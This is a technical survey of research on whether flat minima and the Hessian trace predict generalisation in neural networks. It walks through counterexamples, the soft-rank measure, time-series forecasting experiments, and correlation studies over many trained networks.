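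The link between flatness and low rank depends on the measurements. Suppose the only measurement is that the diagonal entries sum to 2. The rank-1 matrix with diagonal (2, 0) and the rank-2 matrix with diagonal (1, 1) both fit. With two layers, the smallest Hessian trace is 4 for both. With three layers, it is 7.56 for the rank-1 matrix and 6 for the rank-2 matrix, so the higher-rank matrix has the flatter minimum.

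### Flattest solutions that fail

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a simple task on which a flattest solution can generalize as badly as possible. Each input is d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The model is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases in its hidden units, trained with squared loss.

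Such a network can memorise its data by giving each training example its own hidden unit. The unit's kink lies just short of the example, so the unit responds only to that input. The network outputs 0 on every input outside the training set, so with 30 numbers per input and 100 training examples, it is useless on all but 100 of about a billion inputs.

To see why no interpolating solution is flatter, take one training example x with label y. The squared length of the output's gradient is the sum, over the units that respond to x, of

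(outer weight)² × (|x|² + 1) + (unit's output)²

The sum of the squares of two numbers is at least twice their product, and the outer weights times the units' outputs must add up to y. The total is therefore at least 2√(|x|² + 1) |y|, which is 11.1 for d = 30. If a unit is used for only one example, its two terms can be made equal, so the memorising network reaches this minimum on every example.

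A network with four units also reaches a weight trace of 11.1. Each unit responds to one of the four combinations of the first two numbers, and the network is right on every input. The best and worst solutions to this task therefore have the same weight trace.

Small changes to the architecture alter the result. Wen and colleagues prove that, in networks without bias constants, all flattest solutions generalise once n exceeds a constant times d log d, with a test error of order d/n up to logarithmic factors. They also trained networks with d = 30 and n = 100, using SAM on batches of one example, which tends to find solutions with a small trace. The table includes two architectures with simplified normalisation layers.

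| Hidden layer | Do all flattest solutions generalise? | Did the network trained with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias, simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Bias, simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with bias and no normalisation, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution performed much worse on the test set. With layer normalisation, a memorising solution and solutions that generalise share the smallest trace. SAM found one that generalised, so something other than the trace must explain that result.

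*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) gives a counterexample with a convex loss, which has no bad local minima. Each example z is a random list of 2ⁿ zeros and ones, where n is the number of training examples. A simple version of the loss is ½ Σ zᵢwᵢ², so a weight affects the loss only on examples that have a 1 in its position. With 2ⁿ positions, the chance that at least one is 0 in all n training examples is about 63 per cent. The weight there can take any value without changing the training loss, but it affects the loss on about half of new examples.

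They then modify the loss so that it stays exactly zero within a distance ρ of some minimum. In the modified problem, one solution is perfectly flat in its neighbourhood but has a test loss that does not shrink as n grows, while a sharp solution has the lowest possible test loss. The example shows that a flat solution can fail to generalise even when the loss is convex. It does not show that sharpness helps, because the sharp solution lies on the edge of a flat region whose other points are equally good.

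Schliserman and colleagues also prove that a version of SAM can converge to a flat solution that generalises poorly on problems where ordinary gradient descent generalises well. They describe this as a worst case. The number of weights must be exponential in the number of training examples n, so with 300 examples the construction would need more weights than there are atoms in the observable universe.

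### Does the failure depend on discrete data?

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, argue that both counterexamples reveal little about realistic data. They study multi-index models, in which the label depends only on the input's components along a few directions. The inputs have d independent standard normal entries, there are n = d training examples, and the network has one hidden layer of at least n units and no bias constants. To remove the effect of rescaling, they compare networks by the smallest trace among each network's rescaled copies.

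For ReLU units, they find that the smallest trace of any interpolating solution is of order √d. A solution whose units point almost at right angles to the relevant directions generalises badly. Its trace is at least of order √(dn), and rescaling cannot make it one of the flattest. With n = d = 10,000, the two traces are 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They also prove that interpolating solutions with small, evenly spread output weights generalise, and they identify these with the flattest solutions. The excess test loss is at most of order n^(−1/2) if the label noise is small enough. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 units, the noise must have a standard deviation below about a millionth, and real labels are rarely that clean.

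They reply to Wen and colleagues that the memorising network needs every training input to be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the inputs. They say that this does not happen for n = d normally distributed inputs, but it always does, because d random points in d dimensions form a simplex with a corner at each point, just as three random points in three dimensions form a triangle. Even a million random points in 100 dimensions would almost certainly all be corners, because in high dimensions each point lies far out in its own direction.

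The counterexample therefore carries over to their data. With 100 random inputs of 100 entries each and noiseless labels ReLU(x₁), a network with only the correct unit has a trace of about 10 when its weights are rescaled to make the trace as small as possible. The memorising network with bias constants has a trace of about 8, the lowest possible for an interpolating solution. It predicts 0 for almost every new input, so its test loss is 0.25, compared with 0 for the correct network.

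Removing the bias terms does not help when n = d, because for each training example one can still choose a direction that has a positive inner product with that example and a negative inner product with all the others. A unit with this direction is active on only that training example, so the trace again reaches its minimum. But about half of these units are active on a new input, and the prediction is far off. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' positive result for networks without bias, which requires more than d log d examples.

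Vardhan and colleagues' theorems do not cover these networks because they assume the weights are fixed before the data are drawn. A unit whose direction is fixed in advance responds to about half of the examples, while a memorising unit responds to one. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for a single model, not for all interpolating solutions at once. Their experiments have the same limitation, since they drew the hidden units' directions at random without using the training inputs and optimised only the output weights.

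The objection to the convex counterexample is stronger. The counterexample needs a coordinate that is exactly 0 in every training example, which does not happen with normally distributed data, and its loss function does not correspond to any ordinary regression or classification task.

### The Takeuchi criterion and the soft rank

Perhaps flatness matters, but the trace is the wrong way to measure it. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) argues this from the Takeuchi information criterion, a 1976 formula for the generalisation gap.

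For a model with one weight, the formula takes a few lines. Let H be the curvature of the expected loss at its best weight, and let C be the variance of a single example's gradient there. The gradient of the training loss at that weight is not exactly zero but a random number g with variance C/n. Training therefore moves the weight by −g/H. This raises the expected loss by g²/(2H) and lowers the training loss by the same amount, so the gap is g²/H, which on average is C/(nH). For many weights, the gap is

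tr(C H⁻¹) / n

In this formula, a larger curvature H makes the gap smaller if C is fixed, because the data determine the weights more precisely. But C usually grows with H. The two are equal if the network is calibrated and its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. A calibrated classifier is right, for example, in 70 per cent of the cases in which it gives its answer a probability of 70 per cent. When C = H, the trace of CH⁻¹ is the number of weights, so the curvature does not affect the gap.

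Weight decay changes this. Adding a penalty of ½λ|w|² to the loss adds λ to every eigenvalue h of the Hessian, and the gap becomes approximately 1/n times

tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹) = Σ h/(h + λ)

Shoham and colleagues call this sum the soft rank. A direction with curvature far above λ adds almost 1 to it, and one with curvature far below λ adds almost 0. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data, rather than the penalty, determine the weights. The approximation assumes many examples and a small λ.

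The trace can give the opposite order. Here are two spectra with four eigenvalues each:

| | One steep direction | Four moderate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Weight trace | 20 | 4 |
| Soft rank, λ = 0.1 | 0.995 | 3.64 |
| Predicted gap, n = 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |
| Soft rank, λ = 10 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The first minimum is five times sharper than the second by the trace, but at λ = 0.1 its predicted gap is less than a third as large. At λ = 10 the soft rank puts the two minima in the same order as the trace, because each of the second minimum's four moderate directions adds only 1/11 to the soft rank, while the first minimum's steep direction still adds 2/3.

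Shoham and colleagues give two answers to the problem of layer rescaling. First, weight decay penalises unbalanced copies of a network, so training with it does not end at them. Second, as λ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling does not change. In the two-weight network with λ = 0.01, moving from a = w = 1 to a = 0.1, w = 10 raises the trace 50-fold but the soft rank only from 0.995 to 0.9999. Confidence is still a problem because it lowers the soft rank. In the one-weight classifier with λ = 0.001, the soft rank at x = 1 falls from 0.99 at w = 2 to 0.04 at w = 10.

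For networks that are not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by the ratio of the network's squared error to its uncertainty. Suppose a two-class network assigns each of its answers a probability of 0.99 and is right on all its training examples but on only 90 per cent of new ones. The ratio is 0.01 on the training data and 9.9 on new data. This factor therefore cannot be estimated from the training data when a network is overfitted, which is when knowing the generalization gap would be most useful.

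The tests of the soft rank used fully connected and convolutional networks trained on three image datasets, with various training set sizes, learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap. This correlation is the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the gap rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. All the measures use the Fisher matrix on the training data in place of the Hessian.

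| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Soft rank, layer-by-layer approximation | 0.78 | 89% |
| Soft rank, diagonal entries only | 0.68 | 84% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

The soft rank correlates with the generalization gap much better than the trace does, though the penalty strength λ may account for part of the difference. Increasing λ lowers the soft rank of any Hessian and usually narrows the gap too, whereas the formula for the trace doesn't include λ. The correlation also fell as the networks overfitted more, as the theory predicts. A penalty strong enough to hold all the weights near zero makes both the soft rank and the gap tiny, even though the network has learned nothing.

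## Both traces measured in time-series forecasting networks

Few experiments compare the input trace with the weight trace. Borovykh and colleagues compared them in networks that forecast the next value of a time series from the previous few values. Forecasting is a demanding test because the series are short and noisy, and a large network can fit the noise as easily as the pattern.

Their networks are fully connected and use tanh units. Tanh is an S-shaped function without kinks, so both traces include a residual part. They trained 20 networks per setting, each from different random starting weights. Their loss is the squared error without the factor of 1/2, which doubles every trace relative to the convention used so far but leaves all rankings unchanged.

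| Series | Hidden layers | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent standard normal numbers | 1 or 10, with 500 units each | Nothing; they tracked the traces during training |
| Sine wave, noise 0.1 | 1 or 10, with 500 units each | Training steps (10,000 or 100,000) |
| Sine wave, noise 0.3 | 1 or 10 | Training steps (1,000 or 10,000) |
| Sine wave, noise 0.3 | 1 or 10, with 100 units each | Learning rate; batch size |
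| Daily S&P 500 returns | 2, with 100 units each | Training steps and batch size |
| Daily minimum temperatures, Melbourne | 2, with 100 units each | Training steps and batch size |

The sine series is sin(0.1t) for t from 0 to 100, plus normal noise with the given standard deviation. The network takes five values as input and predicts the sixth. It has 3,000 weights with one hidden layer of 500 units and about 2.25 million with ten such layers, and it is trained on roughly 100 examples.

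Borovykh and colleagues expected the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps to control both traces, but their reasons all have gaps.

### Curvature when the loss stops changing

Suppose the training loss no longer changes from one step to the next. Let g be the gradient of the whole training loss, H its weight Hessian and g_B the gradient on a random batch. A step moves the weights by −ηg_B, and by the second-order approximation it changes the loss on average by −η|g|² + ½η²E[g_BᵀHg_B]. If this change is zero, then

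E[g_BᵀHg_B] / |g|² = 2/η

Borovykh and colleagues solve a single-step version of this equation for H. They conclude that a larger learning rate leads to a smaller Hessian, and so does a smaller batch, because it adds noise to g_B.

The equation does not support that conclusion, because it involves the curvature only along the batch gradients, while the trace covers every direction. The gradients can also adjust so that the equation holds for any curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, prove that the ratio is near 2/η whenever SGD oscillates. For a single weight w with loss ½hw² and batches that add noise to its gradient, the ratio at η = 0.1 is 20 whether the curvature h is 1 or 0.01. The squared full gradient averages 5 per cent of the squared batch gradient when h is 1, and 0.05 per cent when h is 0.01.

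Curvature does respond to the learning rate η, but for a different reason. Andreyev and Beneventano trained networks on small images and measured the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. The average of this curvature rose during training to about 2/η and then stayed near that value, whatever the batch size. The top eigenvalue of the full training loss levelled off below 2/η, and it was lower for smaller batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers a mechanism for this gap. The prediction of Borovykh and colleagues therefore has the right sign, at least for the top eigenvalue.

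### SGD noise as noise on the inputs

Borovykh and colleagues link SGD to the input trace by treating the noise in a batch gradient as if it came from noise on the inputs. A small shift of an input changes the weight gradient, to first order, by a term proportional to the shift. They identify this term with the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient. SGD would then amount to training on noisy inputs, which penalises the slope and second derivatives of the learned function. Smaller batches would strengthen the penalty.

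The match holds only to first order, where the noise averages to zero and has no effect on the loss. The penalty comes from the second-order terms, which the match does not cover. The two kinds of noise also differ in size and shape. In the smaller sine network, noise on one example's input has five entries, but that example's weight gradient has 3,000, so input noise cannot reproduce every possible disturbance of that gradient.

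The clearest failure occurs when the model fits the training data exactly. For example, f(x) = wx passes through the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) when w = 1. Every example's gradient is zero there, so SGD has no noise and w stays at 1. Training on noisy copies of the inputs, with noise of size 0.5, moves w to 0.91.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) gives a better-founded account. It proves that for small learning rates, the average path of SGD with shuffled examples stays close to gradient flow on a modified loss, which adds a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. For small batches, the strength of this penalty is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The gradients are taken with respect to the weights, so linking the penalty to the slope of the learned function still requires the layer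 inequalities of Ma and Ying.

### Lower loss and sharper minima

Borovykh and colleagues use a theorem from *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks* (Becker, Zhang and Lee, 2018) to reason about the number of training steps. The theorem treats a network's loss as the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with random interactions. In this model, minima with lower loss are narrower on average. Borovykh and colleagues infer that stopping training early leaves the network at a higher loss and so in a wider region, where it should generalise better.

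Becker and colleagues prove their theorem for a much-simplified network, with ReLU units that switch on and off at random, normally distributed inputs, labels unrelated to the inputs, and weights confined to a sphere. The forecasting networks have tanh units and learn from targets that do depend on the inputs. Becker and colleagues also measure the width of a minimum by the determinant of the Hessian, which is the product of the eigenvalues, while the trace is their sum. A minimum with eigenvalues 0.01 and 10 has a smaller determinant than one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, so it counts as wider, but its trace is about five times as large.

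The larger problem is that the theorem compares different minima, whereas a run that stops early has usually not reached a minimum and is only at an earlier point on the same path. Becker and colleagues also find that the link between low loss and narrowness nearly vanishes in very deep networks, so it would give little reason to stop a ten-layer network early. Andreyev and Beneventano describe an early rise in curvature, which earlier researchers had named progressive sharpening. This rise is a more direct reason to expect larger traces after longer training.

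### Results on pure noise and the noisy sine

The series of independent random numbers has no pattern to learn, and the best forecast is always zero. The networks still fitted the numbers, and both traces rose steeply as the training loss fell, then stayed roughly constant once the loss levelled off.

On the sine with noise 0.1, the networks trained for 100,000 steps had lower training errors and larger traces than those trained for 10,000. Borovykh and colleagues report a linear relation, somewhat weaker in the ten-layer networks, between each trace and the generalization error, which they define as the gap between test and training loss. Longer training lowers the training loss, so this gap can grow even if forecasts on new data get no worse. For example, if the training loss fell from 0.010 to 0.002 while the test loss stayed at 0.012, the gap would rise from 0.002 to 0.010.

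With noise 0.3, the traces had to be much smaller to give a similar gap. This follows from the input-noise argument, since tripling the noise requires a trace nine times smaller. One fitted function had an input trace of 0.004 and a test error of 0.14, and another had a trace of 29.1 and a test error of 0.43. For comparison, predicting the true sine would give an error of 0.09, and always predicting its average would give about 0.53.

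The value of 0.004 is puzzlingly small. All five inputs rise and fall with the sine, so a network that follows it must have slopes that add up to about 1, and the squares of those slopes add up to at least 0.2. With the loss that Borovykh and colleagues use, the input trace should be at least 0.4 unless the residual part cancels it. They may have differentiated the average loss over the 100 points, which would divide each trace by 100. This would not change how networks rank on one series, but it would make traces from series of different lengths hard to compare.

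Smaller batches reduced both traces and the gap. Borovykh and colleagues judged batch size and the number of steps to be the most effective controls.

The learning rate was the exception. Larger learning rates gave smaller traces on average, more clearly in the ten-layer networks, but the results for different rates overlapped heavily and included many outliers. Although test error was correlated with the traces, the networks trained with larger learning rates did not forecast significantly better. Borovykh and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, where the network misses part of the pattern as well as the noise.

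Their training method makes that plausible. These runs used the full training set at every step and divided the gradient by its length, so every step had length η. With a single weight and a loss of ½hw², the weight ends up jumping back and forth between two points η apart, whatever the curvature h. It therefore never diverges from a sharp minimum, as it would in ordinary gradient descent, but it never reaches the bottom either. If it jumps between −η/2 and η/2, the loss stays at hη²/8, so doubling the learning rate quadruples the remaining loss.

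They also tested the scaled Hessian wᵀHw, which layer rescaling does not change, on the sine with noise 0.3. It was also linearly related to the gap, with no fewer outliers than the ordinary weight trace. They conclude that rescaling is not a significant problem for minima that SGD finds. The test supports this only for networks with the same architecture and distribution of starting weights, because all the networks in each plot shared both.

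### Stock returns and temperatures

The networks predicted the next day's change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the last five daily changes in the index, in a ten-year interest rate and in the VIX, a measure of expected volatility. Training data ran from January 2017 to 2 February 2018, and test data from then until 13 August 2018. The hit rate is the share of days on which the network got the direction of the change right.

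| Steps | Batch size | Test error | Hit rate | Input trace | First-layer trace | Last-layer trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.80 | 49.0% | 0.73 | 5.60 | 45.16 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2.65 | 51.3% | 0.73 | 4.86 | 45.48 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2.76 | 50.0% | 0.83 | 4.81 | 47.26 |
| 5,000 | 300 | 2.71 | 50.5% | 0.74 | 4.50 | 46.60 |

For Melbourne, the networks predicted the daily minimum temperature from the previous 20 days, using data from 1988 to 1990.

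| Steps | Batch size | Test error | Input trace | First-layer trace | Last-layer trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.078 | 6.05 | 34.9 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.023 | 5.85 | 27.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.030 | 38.4 | 31.9 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 42.6 | 40.9 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 0.37 | 0.032 | 56.7 | 31.7 |

Each row is an average over 20 networks. Neither table includes the middle layer, which holds more than 80 per cent of the weights, so neither gives the full weight trace.

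Borovykh and colleagues write that for the returns, a higher trace "results in a lower hit rate and a higher MSE" (mean squared error). Discussing the same table, they write more cautiously that a larger trace appears to go with worse performance. Their numbers support neither statement well, since the best and worst settings have the same input trace, 0.73, and the worst has the smallest last-layer trace. They make a similar claim about the temperatures. It holds for the input and last-layer traces but not for the first-layer trace, where the largest value, 56.7, goes with a test error of 0.37, and one of the smallest, 6.05, with an error of 0.44.

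The paper reports no rank correlations, but they can be computed from the two tables by giving tied values their average rank. The last row uses the number of training steps as the predictor of test error.

| Predictor | Returns | Temperatures | Temperatures, 5,000 steps only | Temperatures, 10,000 steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trace | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| First-layer trace | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
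| Last-layer trace | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of steps | 0.89 | 0.89 | – | – |

None of the three traces is a useful guide for the returns. With only four settings, ordering them at random gives a correlation of 0.4 or more about three times in eight.

The input trace and the last-layer trace rank the temperature settings well, but hardly better than the number of training steps, which requires no Hessian. Every 5,000-step setting has a lower test error, input trace and last-layer trace than every 10,000-step setting. Longer training may therefore cause both the higher traces and the higher errors. If so, the correlation is weak evidence about networks trained for equally long. In the last two columns, which hold training length fixed, the first-layer trace ranks the settings best. But each column compares only three settings, and the errors after 5,000 steps differ by only 0.01.

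The argument about translating input shifts into weight shifts suggests that the input trace moves with the weights' curvature. In the tables, the input trace follows the last layer's trace closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for the returns and 0.89 for the temperatures. Its correlation with the first layer's trace, which appears in Ma and Ying's inequality, is −0.74 for the returns and 0.26 for the temperatures. This does not contradict the inequality, which is only an upper bound and also depends on the size of the first-layer weights. But a flatter first layer did not indicate a smoother function in these networks.

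### Underfitting

A trace can be small because the network has not fit the noise or because it has not fit the signal. On the sine with noise 0.3, a network that always predicts the average has an input trace of zero and an error of about 0.53. As it learns the sine, its trace rises and its test error falls. Once it begins to fit the noise, both rise. Test error is therefore U-shaped in the trace, and the sign of a correlation between them depends on which side of the U the networks are on.

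Qiao and colleagues found such a curve when they varied the learning rate of a ReLU network with 100 hidden units, fitted to 30 noisy points from a triangular peak. Small learning rates gave jagged functions that followed the noise, and the largest gave functions too simple to fit the peak.

In the two tables of real data, halving the number of training steps lowered the test error for every batch size. All the settings therefore seem to overfit, and in that regime a smaller trace goes with a lower test error. Runs of a few hundred steps would probably have had some of the smallest input traces and some of the highest errors, and including them could have weakened or reversed the correlation in the temperature data.

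Borovykh and colleagues also use underfitting to explain why smaller batches did not help on the returns. This explanation is less convincing, because if small batches had kept the networks from learning the signal, the harm should have been greatest in the shorter runs. But the smaller batch had the lower error after 5,000 steps (2.65 against 2.71) and the higher error after 10,000 steps (2.80 against 2.76).

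The training loss helps distinguish the two cases, because a loss far above the variance of the noise means the network is still missing some of the signal. That variance is known for artificial data but not for stock returns, where the signal may be so weak that predicting the average every day is close to the best a network can do.

### Dependent data

The noise argument for the input trace assumes that the pattern in the training data recurs in the test data, although Borovykh and colleagues allow the noise distribution to change. The sine meets this condition by construction, and temperatures roughly meet it because of the seasons, but it is doubtful that stock returns do. If the relation between past and future returns changes, a smooth fit to the old relation can be as wrong as a jagged one, and a trace computed on the training period contains no information about the change.

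Time series also contain fewer independent examples than time steps. In the sine data, consecutive examples share four of their five inputs, and the target of one example is an input of the next. The returns have about 270 training days, fewer than the larger batch size of 300, so the runs with that batch size were in effect full-batch gradient descent unless the batches contained repeated examples.

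The test period has the same weakness. It covers about 130 trading days, so the difference between the best and worst hit rates, 2.3 percentage points, is about three days. Averaging over 20 networks reduces the effect of random starting weights but not the effect of the period chosen, because every network is tested on the same days. Borovykh and colleagues also do not report how much the results varied across the 20 networks, so it is unclear whether a difference such as 2.71 against 2.76 is real.

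### Later forecasting networks

Later work on forecasting has mostly measured the Hessian's top eigenvalue instead of its trace. In *SAMformer*, Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) built a small transformer and tested it on an artificial problem, in which the next 96 values of seven series are a linear function of the previous 512 values plus noise. With ordinary training, the network overfitted badly, even with 10,000 training examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) brought it to the right solution and cut the top eigenvalue by a factor of about 10,000. On standard forecasting benchmarks, their network trained with SAM beat the best earlier multivariate model, TSMixer, by 14.33 per cent.

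In the same experiment, Ilbert and colleagues froze the transformer's attention weights at their random starting values. Its top eigenvalue was again orders of magnitude lower than after ordinary training. Both flat networks forecast better than the sharp one, but the network with frozen attention still fell short of the best solution, so flatness alone was not enough to reach it.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Lost in the Non-convex Loss Landscape*, studied large models pre-trained on many time series. Further training of all the weights on a new series gave the lowest training loss but a higher test loss than training the same kind of model from scratch. They attribute this to sharp minima left by pre-training. Averaging the pre-trained weights with random ones before the further training improved eight models.

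Their explanation is weaker than their results. They approximate the loss as quadratic between the pre-trained and the random weights, but a quadratic has the same Hessian everywhere, so it cannot be sharp at one end and flat at the other. They also argue that random weights lie in a flat region because the Hessian's trace is large relative to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This ratio measures how evenly the curvature is spread, regardless of its size. It is 10 whether a Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 1,000 or 100 eigenvalues of 0.001.

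## The weight trace across larger collections of trained networks

The forecasting results compare only three to six settings at a time, too few to separate a real relation from chance. In larger studies, researchers train dozens or thousands of networks with different settings, such as learning rate, batch size or weight decay. They then check how closely the networks' ranking by a curvature measure on the training data matches their ranking by test error. A positive correlation means that sharper networks tend to have higher test error.

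### Pooling can reverse a correlation

Suppose someone trains six networks at three learning rates. Three are trained on plain images and three with data augmentation, which randomly shifts and rotates the images.

| Images | Learning rate | Weight trace | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | High | 10 | 20% |
| Plain | Medium | 20 | 21% |
| Plain | Low | 30 | 22% |
| Augmented | High | 40 | 10% |
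| Augmented | Medium | 50 | 11% |
| Augmented | Low | 60 | 12% |

Within each group of three, the rank correlation between trace and error is 1. Over all six networks it is −0.54, because augmentation raises the trace and lowers the error. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The correlation within a group is relevant for choosing a learning rate, and the pooled one for choosing among all six networks. Pooling can also create a correlation that is absent from every group, which is a risk whenever training length varies, as it did in the temperature forecasts.

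The granulated Kendall score reduces this problem. For each setting, such as the learning rate, one calculates Kendall's correlation within every group of networks that differ only in that setting, then averages over the groups. The score is the mean of these averages over all settings. In the example, the learning rate gives 1 and augmentation gives −1, so the score is 0, while Kendall's correlation over all six networks is −0.2. Because the score is still an average, a value near zero can come from two strong relations of opposite sign.

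### Early studies

Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues used this score in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), a study of more than 40 measures and over 10,000 trained networks. Cheng and colleagues highlight two measures that combine sharpness with the size of the weights. The one based on the average rise in loss under noise scored 0.360, and the one based on the worst-case rise scored 0.398. A score of 0.4 means the measure orders about 70 per cent of the compared pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Leaving out the size of the weights changed the correlation little, which counts against the PAC-Bayes argument that sharpness and weight size matter jointly.

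Shoham and colleagues recount that researchers at first considered the top eigenvalue a good gauge of generalisation, until Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that in some settings it correlated negatively with the generalisation gap. The trace has since become the leading measure. Replacing the top eigenvalue with the trace may not help much, because Cheng and colleagues found that the two misordered similar shares of network pairs.

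The most favourable result for the trace comes from language models. Hong Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that tested the trace penalty, compared models that had the same pretraining loss and so predicted text equally well after their initial training. Taleghani and colleagues report that such models can still differ on later tasks, and that flatness tracked these differences better than the pretraining loss did. According to Shoham and colleagues, the Hessian trace during pretraining correlated strongly with the gap on later tasks. Comparing models at equal loss removes one source of confusion, but it also makes the loss easy to outperform as a predictor, because a loss that all the models share cannot rank them.

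### Curvature at a point and at a distance

Cheng and colleagues trained 590 networks in twelve groups. Networks in the same group shared an architecture, optimiser and dataset but varied in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept the 455 networks whose training loss was at most 0.01, for which the generalisation gap and the test loss give nearly the same ranking.

They report the share of network pairs that each measure puts in the wrong order. Kendall's correlation is one minus twice that share, and the table gives it for eight of the groups. The adaptive trace scales the Hessian by the sizes of the weights, and the finite-scale trace here uses noise that moves a typical weight by half its size. The function norm is the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average score.

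| Networks | Adaptive trace | Finite-scale trace | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.11 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | −0.27 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| VGG-13 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | −0.14 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | −0.70 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
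| Wide ResNet without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | −0.16 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Vision transformer without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

In six of the eight groups, networks with a smaller adaptive trace tended to have a larger gap. The relation was strong among the vision transformers, where choosing the flatter of two networks would have been wrong 85 per cent of the time. The finite-scale trace correlated positively with the gap in every group, although in one the correlation was close to zero.

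Confidence can explain much of this difference. In the one-weight classifier, raising w from 2 to 10 cuts the adaptive trace at x = 1 about 90-fold. The finite-scale trace, which tends to half the adaptive trace as the noise shrinks, hardly changes:

| Classifier | Half the adaptive trace | Finite-scale trace, σ = 0.5 | Test loss if 5% of labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
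| w = 10 | 0.0023 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For w = 10, noise of this size occasionally makes the weight negative. The classifier is then confidently wrong, and the loss is large. A confident network therefore looks flat under tiny shifts but not under large ones, and its test loss is high because each mistake adds a large loss.

The function norm's success is less impressive than it looks because scaling up the class scores of a network that fits its training data raises its test loss without changing any decision. The same problem affects Forouzesh and colleagues' plots of output sensitivity. Cheng and colleagues measured the gap in loss, so their correlations may not hold for the share of test examples a network gets wrong.

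### Two measures at once

Jiang and colleagues combined sharpness and weight size into single numbers using fixed formulas. Cheng and colleagues suspected that this loses information, so they keep the two measures separate and predict that one network has a smaller generalization gap than another only when it is lower on both. Two networks that meet this condition are a candidate pair, and the Pareto contradiction rate is the share of candidate pairs for which the prediction is wrong.

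Consider four invented networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |

B is flatter than C but more complex, so B and C are not a candidate pair. The other five pairs are candidates. The predictions are right for the three pairs that include A and wrong for B against D and C against D. Two of the five predictions are therefore wrong, a contradiction rate of 40 per cent.

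Cheng and colleagues tested all sixteen pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. The sharpness measures are the trace and the top eigenvalue, each at a point and at a finite scale. The complexity measures are the function norm, the length of the weight vector, and two norms built from products of weights across layers. The researchers also fitted the gap as a weighted sum of the two measures in a pairing and report R², the share of the variation in the gap that the sum explains. The table gives contradiction rates for four of the pairings and R² for the finite-scale trace with the function norm.

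| Networks | Adaptive trace, weight length | Finite-scale trace, weight length | Adaptive trace, function norm | Finite-scale trace, function norm | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| VGG-13 | 13.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 0.85 |
| VGG-13 without normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.85 |
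| Wide ResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% | 0.82 |
| Wide ResNet without normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer without normalisation | 24.5% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 12.8% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-13 pooled, two optimisers | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 0.32 |

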